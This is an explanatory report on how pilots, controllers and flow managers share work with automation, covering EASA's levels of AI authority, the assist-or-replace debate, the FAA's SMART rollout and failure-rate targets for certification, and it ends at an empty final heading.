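# Human and AI roles in cockpits and air traffic control, and the conditions for greater autonomy

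## Who does what in aviation today, and what AI would change

Air traffic management (ATM) covers the services that keep aircraft apart and match traffic to the capacity of airspace and airports. Controllers provide these services from the ground, pilots fly the aircraft, and both rely heavily on automation. An autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey, and software warns controllers when two aircraft are heading too close together. Nearly all of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote before it entered service. Manufacturers, researchers and air navigation service providers (the organisations that employ controllers) now propose to add artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data, for tasks ranging from advising a controller to standing in for one of the two pilots.

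Any such system needs a regulator's approval. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets worldwide standards, which its member states write into national law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists four core processes in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023): certification, rulemaking, the approval of organisations, and standardisation across member states. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control, as its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates aviation safety in the United Kingdom, which left the EASA system at the end of 2020.

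### One flight, gate to gate

Some hours before a US airline's flight leaves London Heathrow for New York, a dispatcher in the airline's operations centre works out the route, the fuel and the alternate airports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* (1996), the dispatcher and the captain must both sign the release, and may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher's job continues after take-off. For domestic flights, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher responsible for monitoring progress, passing on safety information, and cancelling or replanning the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. The rule for international flights is much the same. European rules make the airline responsible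 for operational control and do not require a dispatcher who shares the captain's legal responsibility, so automating dispatch would displace a different role in Europe than in the US.

The captain and first officer divide the work on the flight deck by task more than by rank. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring works the radio, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and the other pilot, and calls out any departure from the plan. They commonly swap these tasks from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command. *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, part of the FAA's manual for pilots, gives the pilot in command final authority over the safe operation of the aircraft and the power to depart from the flight rules in an emergency that needs immediate action.

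About 16 controllers handle the flight in turn, according to *A great relay race in the skies* (2013) by NATS, the main UK air navigation service provider. Three of them work in the Heathrow tower. A delivery controller gives the initial clearance, a ground movement controller approves the pushback and taxi route, and an air controller lines the aircraft up and clears it for take-off. At around 3,000 feet, the air controller hands the flight to a terminal controller at Swanwick, some 70 miles away, who guides it up to 13,000 feet through London's crowded airspace. An area controller, also called an en-route controller, then guides it west and up to 26,000 feet. Airspace at that height is divided into sectors, each with its own controller. The flight passes through another UK sector and an Irish one before a NATS controller at Prestwick, in Scotland, guides it out over the Atlantic. Controllers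 on the far side repeat the sequence in reverse. Near the destination, approach controllers put arrivals into an efficient landing order and send aircraft into holding patterns when the airport is busy, according to the UK careers service Prospects. NATS (2015) reports that most of the world's controllers are area controllers.

Pilots and controllers negotiate more than the word "control" suggests. The controller issues a clearance, the pilot reads back its key items, and the controller must catch any mistake in the readback. The FAA expects pilots to comply promptly with an assigned heading or altitude, but also to question one they believe is wrong and to ask for a different clearance if the first looks unsafe. On final approach, either the pilot or the controller can decide to break off the landing. The pilot must climb away if the runway is not adequately in sight at the decision height,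 or if they judge that a safe landing is not possible, and the controller can order the same manoeuvre.

Responsibility can even shift during a flight. A pilot who accepts an instruction to follow another aircraft by sight takes over responsibility for staying clear of it from the controller. Role allocation (the decision about which tasks a person does, which a machine does and who has the final say) is therefore already fluid between the people involved.

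The FAA describes the overlap between pilots' and controllers' duties as intentional, so that one can make up for a failure by the other. This overlap complicates the use of AI in either role and is easy to overlook. A system that issued flawless clearances but missed a pilot's wrong readback would remove a safeguard, as would one that flew the aircraft well but never questioned a bad heading from a controller.

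### Keeping aircraft apart, and deciding how many may come

Someone outside the cockpit and the tower may have decided when the flight could take off before it left its gate. If too many flights plan to use a sector on its route, the flight can receive a calculated take-off time, known as a slot. In Europe, slots come from the Network Manager, a central service provided by EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental ATM organisation. Local flow managers in the control centres help provide this service, as BULATSA's *Air traffic flow management (ATFM)* describes for Bulgaria. The aircraft may take off from 5 minutes before its slot to 10 minutes after it, according to the Dutch provider LVNL (2024), and the slot arrives no more than two hours before the flight's estimated departure from the gate.

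Flow management of this kind is different from separation, which means keeping each pair of aircraft at least a minimum distance apart, typically 3 nautical miles near an airport and 5 en route under radar, or 1,000 feet vertically. A predicted loss of that distance is called a conflict, and the controller has minutes to resolve it. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* requires US controllers to put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts first, and leaves the order of their other duties to good judgement.

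A flow manager works with the number of flights per hour. ICAO's rules require a flow management service wherever demand exceeds, or may exceed, the capacity that controllers have declared, according to the *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026) from CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers. The toolkit advises looking for more capacity before restricting flights, for example by redrawing sectors, adding staff or changing how an airport uses its runways. A ground delay programme holds aircraft at their departure airports and releases them to match the landing slots available at the destination. An airspace flow programme does the same for a congested block of airspace and can also cover aircraft already in the air. Slowing down can delay a flight by only about 2 to 3 minutes per hour, however, so most of a long delay has to happen on the ground.

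Thunderstorms show the work at its hardest. In the FAA's *Traffic Management Overview*, a storm over a single airport is a matter for the two hours beforehand, and managers can put approaching aircraft into holding stacks until it clears. A line of storms across a region needs a plan 2 to 6 hours ahead, usually a cap on the number of aircraft per hour that may cross a boundary drawn on the map. If the weather closes the airspace altogether, managers need 4 to 8 hours to reroute everyone. They choose among these measures by experience, on uncertain forecasts, while trying to share the delay fairly among the airlines. (Vocabulary is a trap here. "Tactical" in this FAA account means less than two hours ahead, whereas ICAO's flow management manual uses it for anything done on the day of operations. A vendor's claim to have a "tactical" AI tool means little without a number of hours attached.)

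The case for AI differs between separation and flow management. An AI system's performance at separation is comparatively easy to score, because the aircraft either kept the minimum distance or did not. But a wrong instruction can lead to a collision within minutes, which leaves little time for a second opinion. In flow management, a manager who receives a recommendation four hours ahead can examine it, compare it with alternatives and change the plan when the forecast changes, and a poor choice usually results in delay. Performance is harder to score, though, because a plan that cuts total delay by shifting it onto one airline may be better or worse than another depending on what one thinks is fair, and past traffic data can't settle that question.

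Flow management still affects safety, because it is meant to stop a sector from receiving more aircraft than its controller can handle. A model that overestimated a sector's capacity could send too many aircraft to a controller whose first duty is to keep them separated. The lower stakes are a reason to start with flow, using AI to advise a manager who has time to check its output, but that checking is still necessary. The FAA's AI roadmap offers limited help here because it covers aircraft and related systems and excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient.

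### What the existing automation does

An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to hold a heading, an altitude, a speed or a path. The flight management system stores the route and aircraft performance data, calculates position, fuel and arrival times, and sends steering targets to the autopilot. Pilots load the route, check it, choose the mode and intervene when the result is not what they want. Some aircraft can land automatically at suitably equipped airports. In the control centre, conflict-alert software projects each aircraft's track, generally a couple of minutes ahead, and sounds a warning if two projections come too close together. The controller judges whether the warning is genuine and decides which aircraft to turn, climb or descend.

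Some of these machines already have considerable authority, meaning the power to carry out a decision without a person's prior approval. For example, some can land an aircraft automatically in fog, which is among the most consequential manoeuvres. Regulators are comfortable with this largely because of how engineers design such equipment. Engineers set requirements for the whole aircraft, use them to derive requirements for each system, and then do the same for each item of hardware or software within it. They test in the opposite direction, from item to aircraft. At every step, an engineer can explain why a lower-level requirement exists and which higher one it serves. If a conflict alert sounds too often, somebody can find the threshold responsible and change it.

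Automation can be unsafe even when its behaviour is specified in advance. The flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, worked as designed but relied on readings from a single faulty sensor. Pilots can also misread which mode their automation is in. But investigators could trace the 737 MAX software's behaviour to particular design choices, which Boeing could then change.

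### What changes when a model learns from data

EASA defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. To predict how steeply departing aircraft will climb, engineers would conventionally write equations based on physics and the manufacturer's performance figures. With machine learning, they collect data on many thousands of past climbs and feed it to a model, often a neural network, which is a large set of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's predictions come close to what the aircraft did. The engineers choose the data, the type of model and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rule that turns an input into a prediction.

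Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. Neural networks break this assumption because, as the FAA points out, an engineer cannot trace thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic to written requirements. Engineers can still specify what the model should achieve and test whether it does, but they lack the intermediate requirements that would show why it does and whether it will keep doing so in untested cases.

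Failure analysis is also harder for the same reason. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace each one's effect on the aircraft. The FAA warns that a learned model's abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify beforehand. For now, the agency proposes heavy stress testing of the model, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft around it.

This matters most when inputs are unfamiliar. If the climb predictor's training examples all came from one control centre, a new aircraft type or a redesigned departure route could produce inputs unlike any in its training data. It would still produce a number, and the number might look ordinary. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists sensitivity to changes in operating context and dependence on data quality among the features that distinguish data-driven systems from conventional software.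 It adds that users may trust such systems too much or too little.

The contrast between conventional software and AI has limits. Conventional software also fails in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and according to the FAA, the newest standard for airborne collision avoidance, a safety-critical cockpit function, already uses risk models developed with machine learning. Some AI does not learn from data. EASA's roadmap also covers logic- and knowledge-based systems, which draw inferences from explicit rules and facts, and notes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards them. This suggests that some developers value traceability more than any accuracy a learned model might add.

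EASA holds that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft equipment to be adequate for AI models that stay fixed in service, because those regulations specify the required result. The equipment must perform its intended function, and the designer must reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. But the FAA finds the detailed guidance on how to prove this for software and complex electronics inadequate for learned models.

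The FAA is equally firm that responsibility stays with people and companies. When automation takes over an operator's tasks, responsibility for them shifts to the system's designer, never to the AI. In its roadmap, the agency writes that "AI cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". The distinction is partly about language, but it also matters in practice, because a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to hesitate or admit confusion when it fails, as a colleague would. A neural network will not do that unless engineers have built in a way to detect and signal doubt.

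Anyone who proposes an AI system for one of these jobs, or has to judge the proposal, faces three questions:

1. Should the AI assist the person who now makes the decision, or replace that person? EASA's levels run from support for a human decision to operation with little or no human intervention, and the answer need not be the same for a flow manager, an en-route controller and a first officer.
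2. What would justify giving the system more autonomy, when its designers cannot explain its behaviour line by line and a good record in familiar conditions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones?
3. May a system change itself once it is in service? The FAA separates learned AI, which stays fixed until its developer issues a new version, from learning AI, which goes on adapting in operation, and it regards the assurance of learning AI as a matter for research.

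## Choosing which decisions to give to AI

A proposal to "use AI in air traffic control" is too vague to approve or reject. An en-route controller watches for conflicts, works out how to resolve them, speaks clearances, checks readbacks, passes aircraft to the next sector, answers pilots' requests and takes charge in an emergency. Each of these functions involves gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Whoever chooses what to give to AI has to note whether a person or a machine does each part today, and set how far the machine may go before a person must agree. People who disagree strongly about "AI controllers" may find that they disagree about only one or two of these parts.

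### From Fitts's list to stages and levels

The best-known early method for dividing work between people and machines came from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council, listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could then give each task to whichever did it better.

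Parts of the list are out of date because Fitts compared people with the machines of his day. Machine learning now does a good deal of pattern recognition and generalising from examples. A model that predicts climb rates from thousands of past climbs does inductive reasoning, which Fitts listed as a human strength. The list is still more accurate about improvisation and judgement, but engineers must revise it with each generation of technology, which makes it a weak basis for a safety argument.

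Other critics rejected the comparison itself. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, and that scoring them on the same scale makes people look like badly built machines. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), argued that a machine cannot take over one task without changing the rest of the job. Conflict-alert software, for example, relieves the controller of some scanning but adds the work of checking its alerts against information it lacks, such as a turn the pilot has just agreed to over the radio. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014 as a first approximation that designers still find useful. That seems fair for a first screening, though the list doesn't settle who has the final say.

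In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a weather radar automates much of the first stage but none of the third.

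The scale for the decision stage has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only when its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

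The three researchers then proposed two rounds of tests for any combination of stages and levels. The first covers the person's workload, awareness of the situation, excessive trust in the machine, and loss of skill. The second covers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. For air traffic control, they accepted extensive automation in gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable. They wanted people to keep making high-risk decisions, except where a person would have no time to respond.

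With a first and a last step added, the model gives an operator or regulator a workable procedure:

1. List the functions in the job, including those that appear in no manual, such as noticing doubt in a pilot's voice.
2. For each function, record who gathers the information, analyses it, decides and acts today.
3. Propose a level of automation for each of those four stages separately.
4. Work out what the change does to the person's workload, picture of the traffic, practice and willingness to question the machine.
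5. Estimate how often the machine will be wrong, how bad a wrong decision could be, and how long a person would have to correct it. If the answers do not support the proposed level, lower it and return to step 4.
6. Write down whose decision stands when the person and the machine disagree.

Dekker and Woods also criticised models of this kind, because a designer can learn little from a division of labour about how the two sides will coordinate. A controller needs to know what the machine is about to do and how to redirect it, and a rating on a ten-point scale doesn't include that information. Designers can use the procedure to find the decisions that matter, but they need to design the working relationship separately.

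### EASA's six levels

European applicants have a more specific scale. An EASA concept paper on machine learning sets out three main levels: Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation. Each level has two parts, and the definitions follow the same four stages from gathering information to acting. EASA offers the paper as a first set of objectives, not yet as definitive guidance.

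| Level | EASA's name | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making, for example by proposing options | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts automatically, as the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the person's supervision | Partial |
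| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a person available to step in | Limited, and used when an alert calls for it |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically without supervision | None |

A tool moves from 1A to 1B when it starts to propose what to do, and from 1B to 2A when it starts to carry out decisions. In cooperation (2A), the AI works towards the person's goal, following a division of tasks fixed in advance. In collaboration (2B), the person and the AI work towards a shared goal, keep a common picture of the situation and can redistribute tasks as they go, so the person gives up part of the authority.

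The boundary between 2B and 3A depends on how closely a person watches the work. A supervisor at 2B follows it as it happens, whereas a person at 3A may step in only after an alert. At 3B nobody is there to step in. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a human can override the AI's decisions at 3A but not at 3B.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a set of slides by Soudain, the manager of EASA's AI programme, adds a box for "autonomous AI" beyond the top of this scale, with a question mark beside it. According to the slides, any work on such systems depends on whether they would be acceptable under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

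A low level does not make a tool low-risk, because the level measures authority and EASA treats the effect on safety as a separate criterion. For example, a Level 1A display that hides an aircraft could do more harm than a Level 2B system that rearranges parking stands.

### One conflict at each level

EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of AI use in air traffic management, according to Soudain. Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet on crossing routes. In eight minutes they will pass 3 nautical miles apart, below the minimum of 5. Turning the first aircraft slightly to pass behind the second would solve the problem, as would moving either one up or down by 1,000 feet. The second aircraft's crew has reported rough air below.

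At Level 1A, the software projects both tracks, highlights the pair and displays the predicted distance. The controller thinks of a solution and speaks the clearance. At Level 1B, the screen also shows two or three solutions in order of preference, perhaps with the extra fuel each would use. The controller picks one, or thinks of another, and still speaks the clearance.

At Level 2A, the controller hands this pair to the system and tells it to use a turn and keep the altitudes unchanged. The system chooses the turn, sends it to the aircraft by data link (text messages between ground and cockpit) and confirms that it has done so. The controller can stop or change the instruction at any point.

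At Level 2B, the system is already handling crossing traffic in the sector while the controller supervises. It plans to descend the second aircraft. The controller, who has heard the report of rough air, tells the system to avoid that altitude, so it plans a turn instead. Either of them could have detected the conflict first, and they can pass the task between them if the controller becomes busy.

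At Level 3A, the system resolves the conflict and the controller may never learn about it. If a storm blocks every turn the system can calculate, it alerts the controller, who takes over with however many minutes remain. At Level 3B, nobody is watching, so the designers must have built the system to handle the storm too.

The work changes more at some steps in the sequence than at others. At 1B the controller sees a suggested answer before forming their own, which can make alternatives harder to think of. At 2A clearances may move entirely from radio to data link. Pilots on a shared frequency overhear each other's instructions and sometimes catch mistakes that way, so the move would remove an informal check.

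Some designs also fall between 1B and 2A. If the software transmits a clearance after the controller presses "accept", the tool resembles 1B because a person approves every instruction, but it also resembles 2A because the software carries the instruction out. An applicant should settle the classification with the regulator early. A harder problem arises when a busy controller accepts every suggestion without examining it, because the machine is then making the decisions in practice even though the tool is still classified as 1B.

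### Assist or replace?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, is one of the firmest advocates of limiting AI to assistance. It told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That would rule out Level 2B and above, and probably 2A as well. Part of its case is accountability. A captain or controller holds a licence, can explain a decision to investigators and can lose the right to work. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable because nobody can trace their reasoning in the same way.

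However, a person can be blamed for a decision without having had real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A controller who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation and no way to check it would fit her description. So the accountability argument supports human decisions only where the person has the time and information to make them. Where that is impossible, the FAA's position that responsibility moves to the system's designer looks more honest.

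The association's other main argument concerns unusual events. It points out that an AI system may stop giving answers, or invent one without warning the user, at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which its developer designed it and showed it to work. People can improvise in such situations. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet shortly after take-off from New York. A controller offered the crew runways at two airports, but the captain judged that he could reach neither and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

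Less dramatic rescues may matter more than famous ones of this kind. An FAA-industry working group reported in 2013 that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA later used that figure to argue that safety analysts study human failures closely but hardly count the occasions when people prevent an accident.

Investigators find human error in a majority of accidents, which is the most familiar argument for replacing people with AI. Replacing them would remove those errors, but it would also remove the unrecorded interventions by which people prevent accidents, and nobody knows the balance well enough to put a number on it. Some of the human error would also shift to the engineers who choose the training data and write the requirements.

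The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002 supports giving some decisions to automation. A lone controller, working two positions while colleagues rested and maintenance had degraded his equipment, told a Tupolev airliner to descend. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, which was the better instruction because the other aircraft's system had ordered a descent. The crew followed the controller, and 71 people died. International guidance afterwards clarified that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system over the controller. This gives the system authority over one narrow function, for the seconds in which a controller's information is likely to be out of date, and most pilots accept it. It also fits the exception that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed for decisions that leave no time for a human response.

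Staff shortages are a more recent argument for giving decisions to AI. *Trump's pick to lead FAA grilled by senators over air traffic control* (Skores, 2025) reported a US shortage of 3,000 controllers and quoted Bryan Bedford, now the FAA's administrator, on "chronic understaffing" and controller fatigue. Training a controller takes two to three years, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Details ATC Modernization Progress, Addresses Staffing Challenges*, and the agency lost up to 500 trainees during a 43-day government shutdown in 2025. Bedford told a business aviation convention in October 2026 that the FAA must keep hiring controllers "at a record pace" (AVweb, *SMART Could Improve Business Aviation Access, Bedford Says*), so he does not treat the shortage as a reason to replace them.

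He has good reason to be cautious. Levels 1A to 2B all require a qualified controller at the position, so they save staff only if each controller can safely handle more traffic. Substantial staff savings begin at 3A, where there is the least evidence. A provider that is short of controllers today can't fix the shortage with a system that is years from approval. If it cuts recruitment in anticipation, it will have fewer people to supervise the system when it arrives.

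The capacity argument for automation has the most developed engineering behind it. Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued from 2001 onwards that busy airspace is often limited by how many aircraft one controller can keep track of, roughly fifteen in a sector. Dividing sectors eventually stops helping, because each new boundary adds handovers between controllers. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, bases its targets for higher automation partly on similar reasoning.

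Erzberger's answer, which became NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept, moves routine separation from the controller to a ground computer. The computer checks for conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, calculates a resolution that also suits the aircraft's route and the weather, and sends it to the cockpit by data link. A separate, simpler system, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), checks only the next two or three minutes and issues an urgent manoeuvre if the main system has missed a conflict. The aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment is the last layer. Controllers handle aircraft that lack the necessary equipment, unusual requests from pilots, and emergencies.

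For equipped aircraft, this would be close to Level 3A on EASA's scale, although the algorithms Erzberger described follow written rules and learn nothing from data. Whether to replace controllers is therefore a separate choice from whether to use machine learning. A provider could use traceable software to keep aircraft separated and use learned models only for tasks such as predicting climb rates. Keeping the two ground systems independent is also worth copying, since an error in the complicated planner need not stop the simple backup from working.

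If automation lets 30 aircraft into a sector where a controller can manage 15, the controller cannot take over all of them when the automation fails. The concept relies on TSAFE and on spacing the traffic out again, so human control is no longer a complete fallback (the means of keeping the operation safe after a failure). An operator who adopts automation at today's traffic levels can reverse the decision, but reversing it becomes much harder once the operator has sold the extra capacity to airlines. A regulator could reasonably require separate approvals for adopting the automation and for selling the extra capacity.

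Assistance also has a weakness. Extensive help can erode the skills a person needs in an unusual event, so keeping someone in charge does not by itself keep them capable. The choice between assisting and replacing a person in a given function depends mostly on how much time they have and whether the action can be reversed. When they have minutes or hours to examine a recommendation, assistance preserves their judgement with few drawbacks. When they have only seconds, their approval may be a formality, and the options are to automate the action or to redesign the operation so that such urgent decisions do not arise.

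Aviation professionals seem to judge AI case by case as well. In a survey on AI ethics published by EASA (2025), professionals across Europe said how comfortable they were with each of eight hypothetical AI applications, how much they trusted it and whether they accepted it. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint of 4, and about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one application. Their main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety. They also worried about losing skills, and a strong majority wanted robust oversight by EASA and national authorities.

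EASA described the results as "cautious optimism", but an average across eight different uses is a poor guide to any one of them. The agency's announcement also leaves out the number of respondents and their split between pilots, controllers, engineers and managers. This matters because people who could lose authority may well answer differently from those who would sell or buy the system. The finding about rejections is more useful because it suggests that a proposer should ask the affected staff about the specific function and level.

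### SMART, an AI tool for flow managers

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times, mostly before aircraft leave the gate.

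The software comes from Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sells a similar tool to airline dispatchers. Its contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. According to FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release announcing the award, the contract also covers building Flow Management Data and Services, the new core system for the FAA's national command centre. SMART is an enhancement to that system.

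People can reject a SMART recommendation at several stages, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) describes. SMART suggests a reroute to the command centre, which can forward it to the local air traffic facility. If the facility accepts the reroute, it goes to the airline, which can also accept or decline it. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company behind SMART, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision" and that his product does not automate air traffic control.

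In the terms of the 2000 model, SMART automates much of the information gathering and analysis, suggests decisions and leaves the action to people. It would probably count as Level 1B on the European scale, which the FAA does not use. The choice of function is also cautious, since flow managers often have hours to reject a bad reroute. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

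On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for its immediate suspension. He said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system, in a region where a midair collision had killed 67 people in January 2025. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* also reported his complaint that controllers had been neither consulted on the design nor trained before the launch. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, confirmed part of this in WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), saying it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to its effect on controllers.

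Beyer called SMART an "AI air traffic control system", which overstates what the tool does. A conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). A week later, he still helped lead a letter from more than two dozen House Democrats asking the FAA to pause the tool. By then he was asking for feedback from controllers and independently verified testing, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Those requests make sense for a tool that manages traffic flow, because a reroute that relieves one sector adds aircraft to another.

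The letter, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published on 9 October, asks whether the FAA completed a formal safety risk assessment, what training staff received, and how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data. It also asks whether a controller or traffic manager can override a recommendation after the local facility's leadership has accepted it. This question is central to role allocation because the human who decides could be a manager, while the controller who receives the traffic has no say. The letter also raises automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, which overworked staff may be more prone to. The following week, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate.

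US dispatchers also have a stake, since they would handle the suggested route changes. Jim Starnes, of the dispatchers' union, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was too early to know SMART's effect.

The tool may also move authority between organisations, even if it takes none from individuals. Bedford told senators earlier in 2026 that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want", WBOI reported. In October, business aviation operators, who fly at short notice, asked him whether the system would favour scheduled airlines. He replied that it would improve business operators' access. Assessors would miss such a shift if they considered only whether a person or a machine decides.

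Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" a week before the launch, according to *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 of the country's en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period.

The early figures are favourable but limited. An FAA official told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART had rerouted more than 200 flights and saved an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is a small sample, since US controllers handle tens of thousands of flights a day, and the average doesn't show whether experienced managers would have found the same routes unaided. Delta Air Lines said that Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. This 86% acceptance rate could reflect good advice or busy staff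 who seldom questioned it. To find out which, the FAA would need to examine the rejected recommendations and check whether staff also turned down bad advice.

Bedford defended the expansion at a House subcommittee hearing on 1 December, which MeriTalk covered in *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said that airlines and others had asked to try the tool on more routes, and that it runs separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. He also said that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route 19 flights bound for Reagan National around a storm that forced them to divert. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, answered that if the tool left controllers' work unchanged, the unions would be confirming it, but "we are hearing the opposite". Another Democrat, Hank Johnson, asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand.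 Bedford named no specific benchmark, but said that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project.

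## Setting the evidence an AI system must provide

Once a proposer has chosen a function and a level of authority, the regulator considers how the function could fail and how much harm would follow. In aviation, the more severe a failure would be, the rarer it must be and the more work the designer must do before approval. The same rule applies to AI, but much of the usual evidence doesn't exist for a model that learned from data.

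### From severity to probability

European and US guidance for large aeroplanes groups failures by their worst likely effect. A minor failure adds slightly to the crew's work. A major one significantly reduces the safety margin or the crew's ability to cope. A hazardous one could kill or seriously injure a few people aboard, and a catastrophic one usually causes many deaths and the loss of the aircraft. The guidance sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

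The limit for each type of catastrophic failure, one per billion flight hours, comes from old accident statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft might have 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this limit equally among them.

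| Worst effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Design assurance level | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Time for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The design assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check each piece of software or complex electronics. Levels range from A, the strictest, to E, which covers items with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A, they must show that their tests exercised every condition in the code that can change a decision.

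DO-178C does not assign software a failure probability, because a programming error is either present or absent from the first day, whereas a pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure. Regulators set a one-in-a-billion limit for flight controls, but nobody verifies that number for software. Engineers complete the level A process, and the regulator accepts the result as good enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper proposing statistical certification of AI, is therefore only half right when it cites the limit as evidence that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for very complex systems.

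The record gives this convention qualified support. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record stems from a failure of software developed under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that claim only because the fault was in the software's requirements.

Ground systems have their own assurance levels, and the provider's safety assessment determines which one applies. Their safety targets differ too. An older EUROCONTROL requirement allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. That limit covered people, procedures and equipment together, so any single tool could account for only a small part of it.

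### How far testing can go

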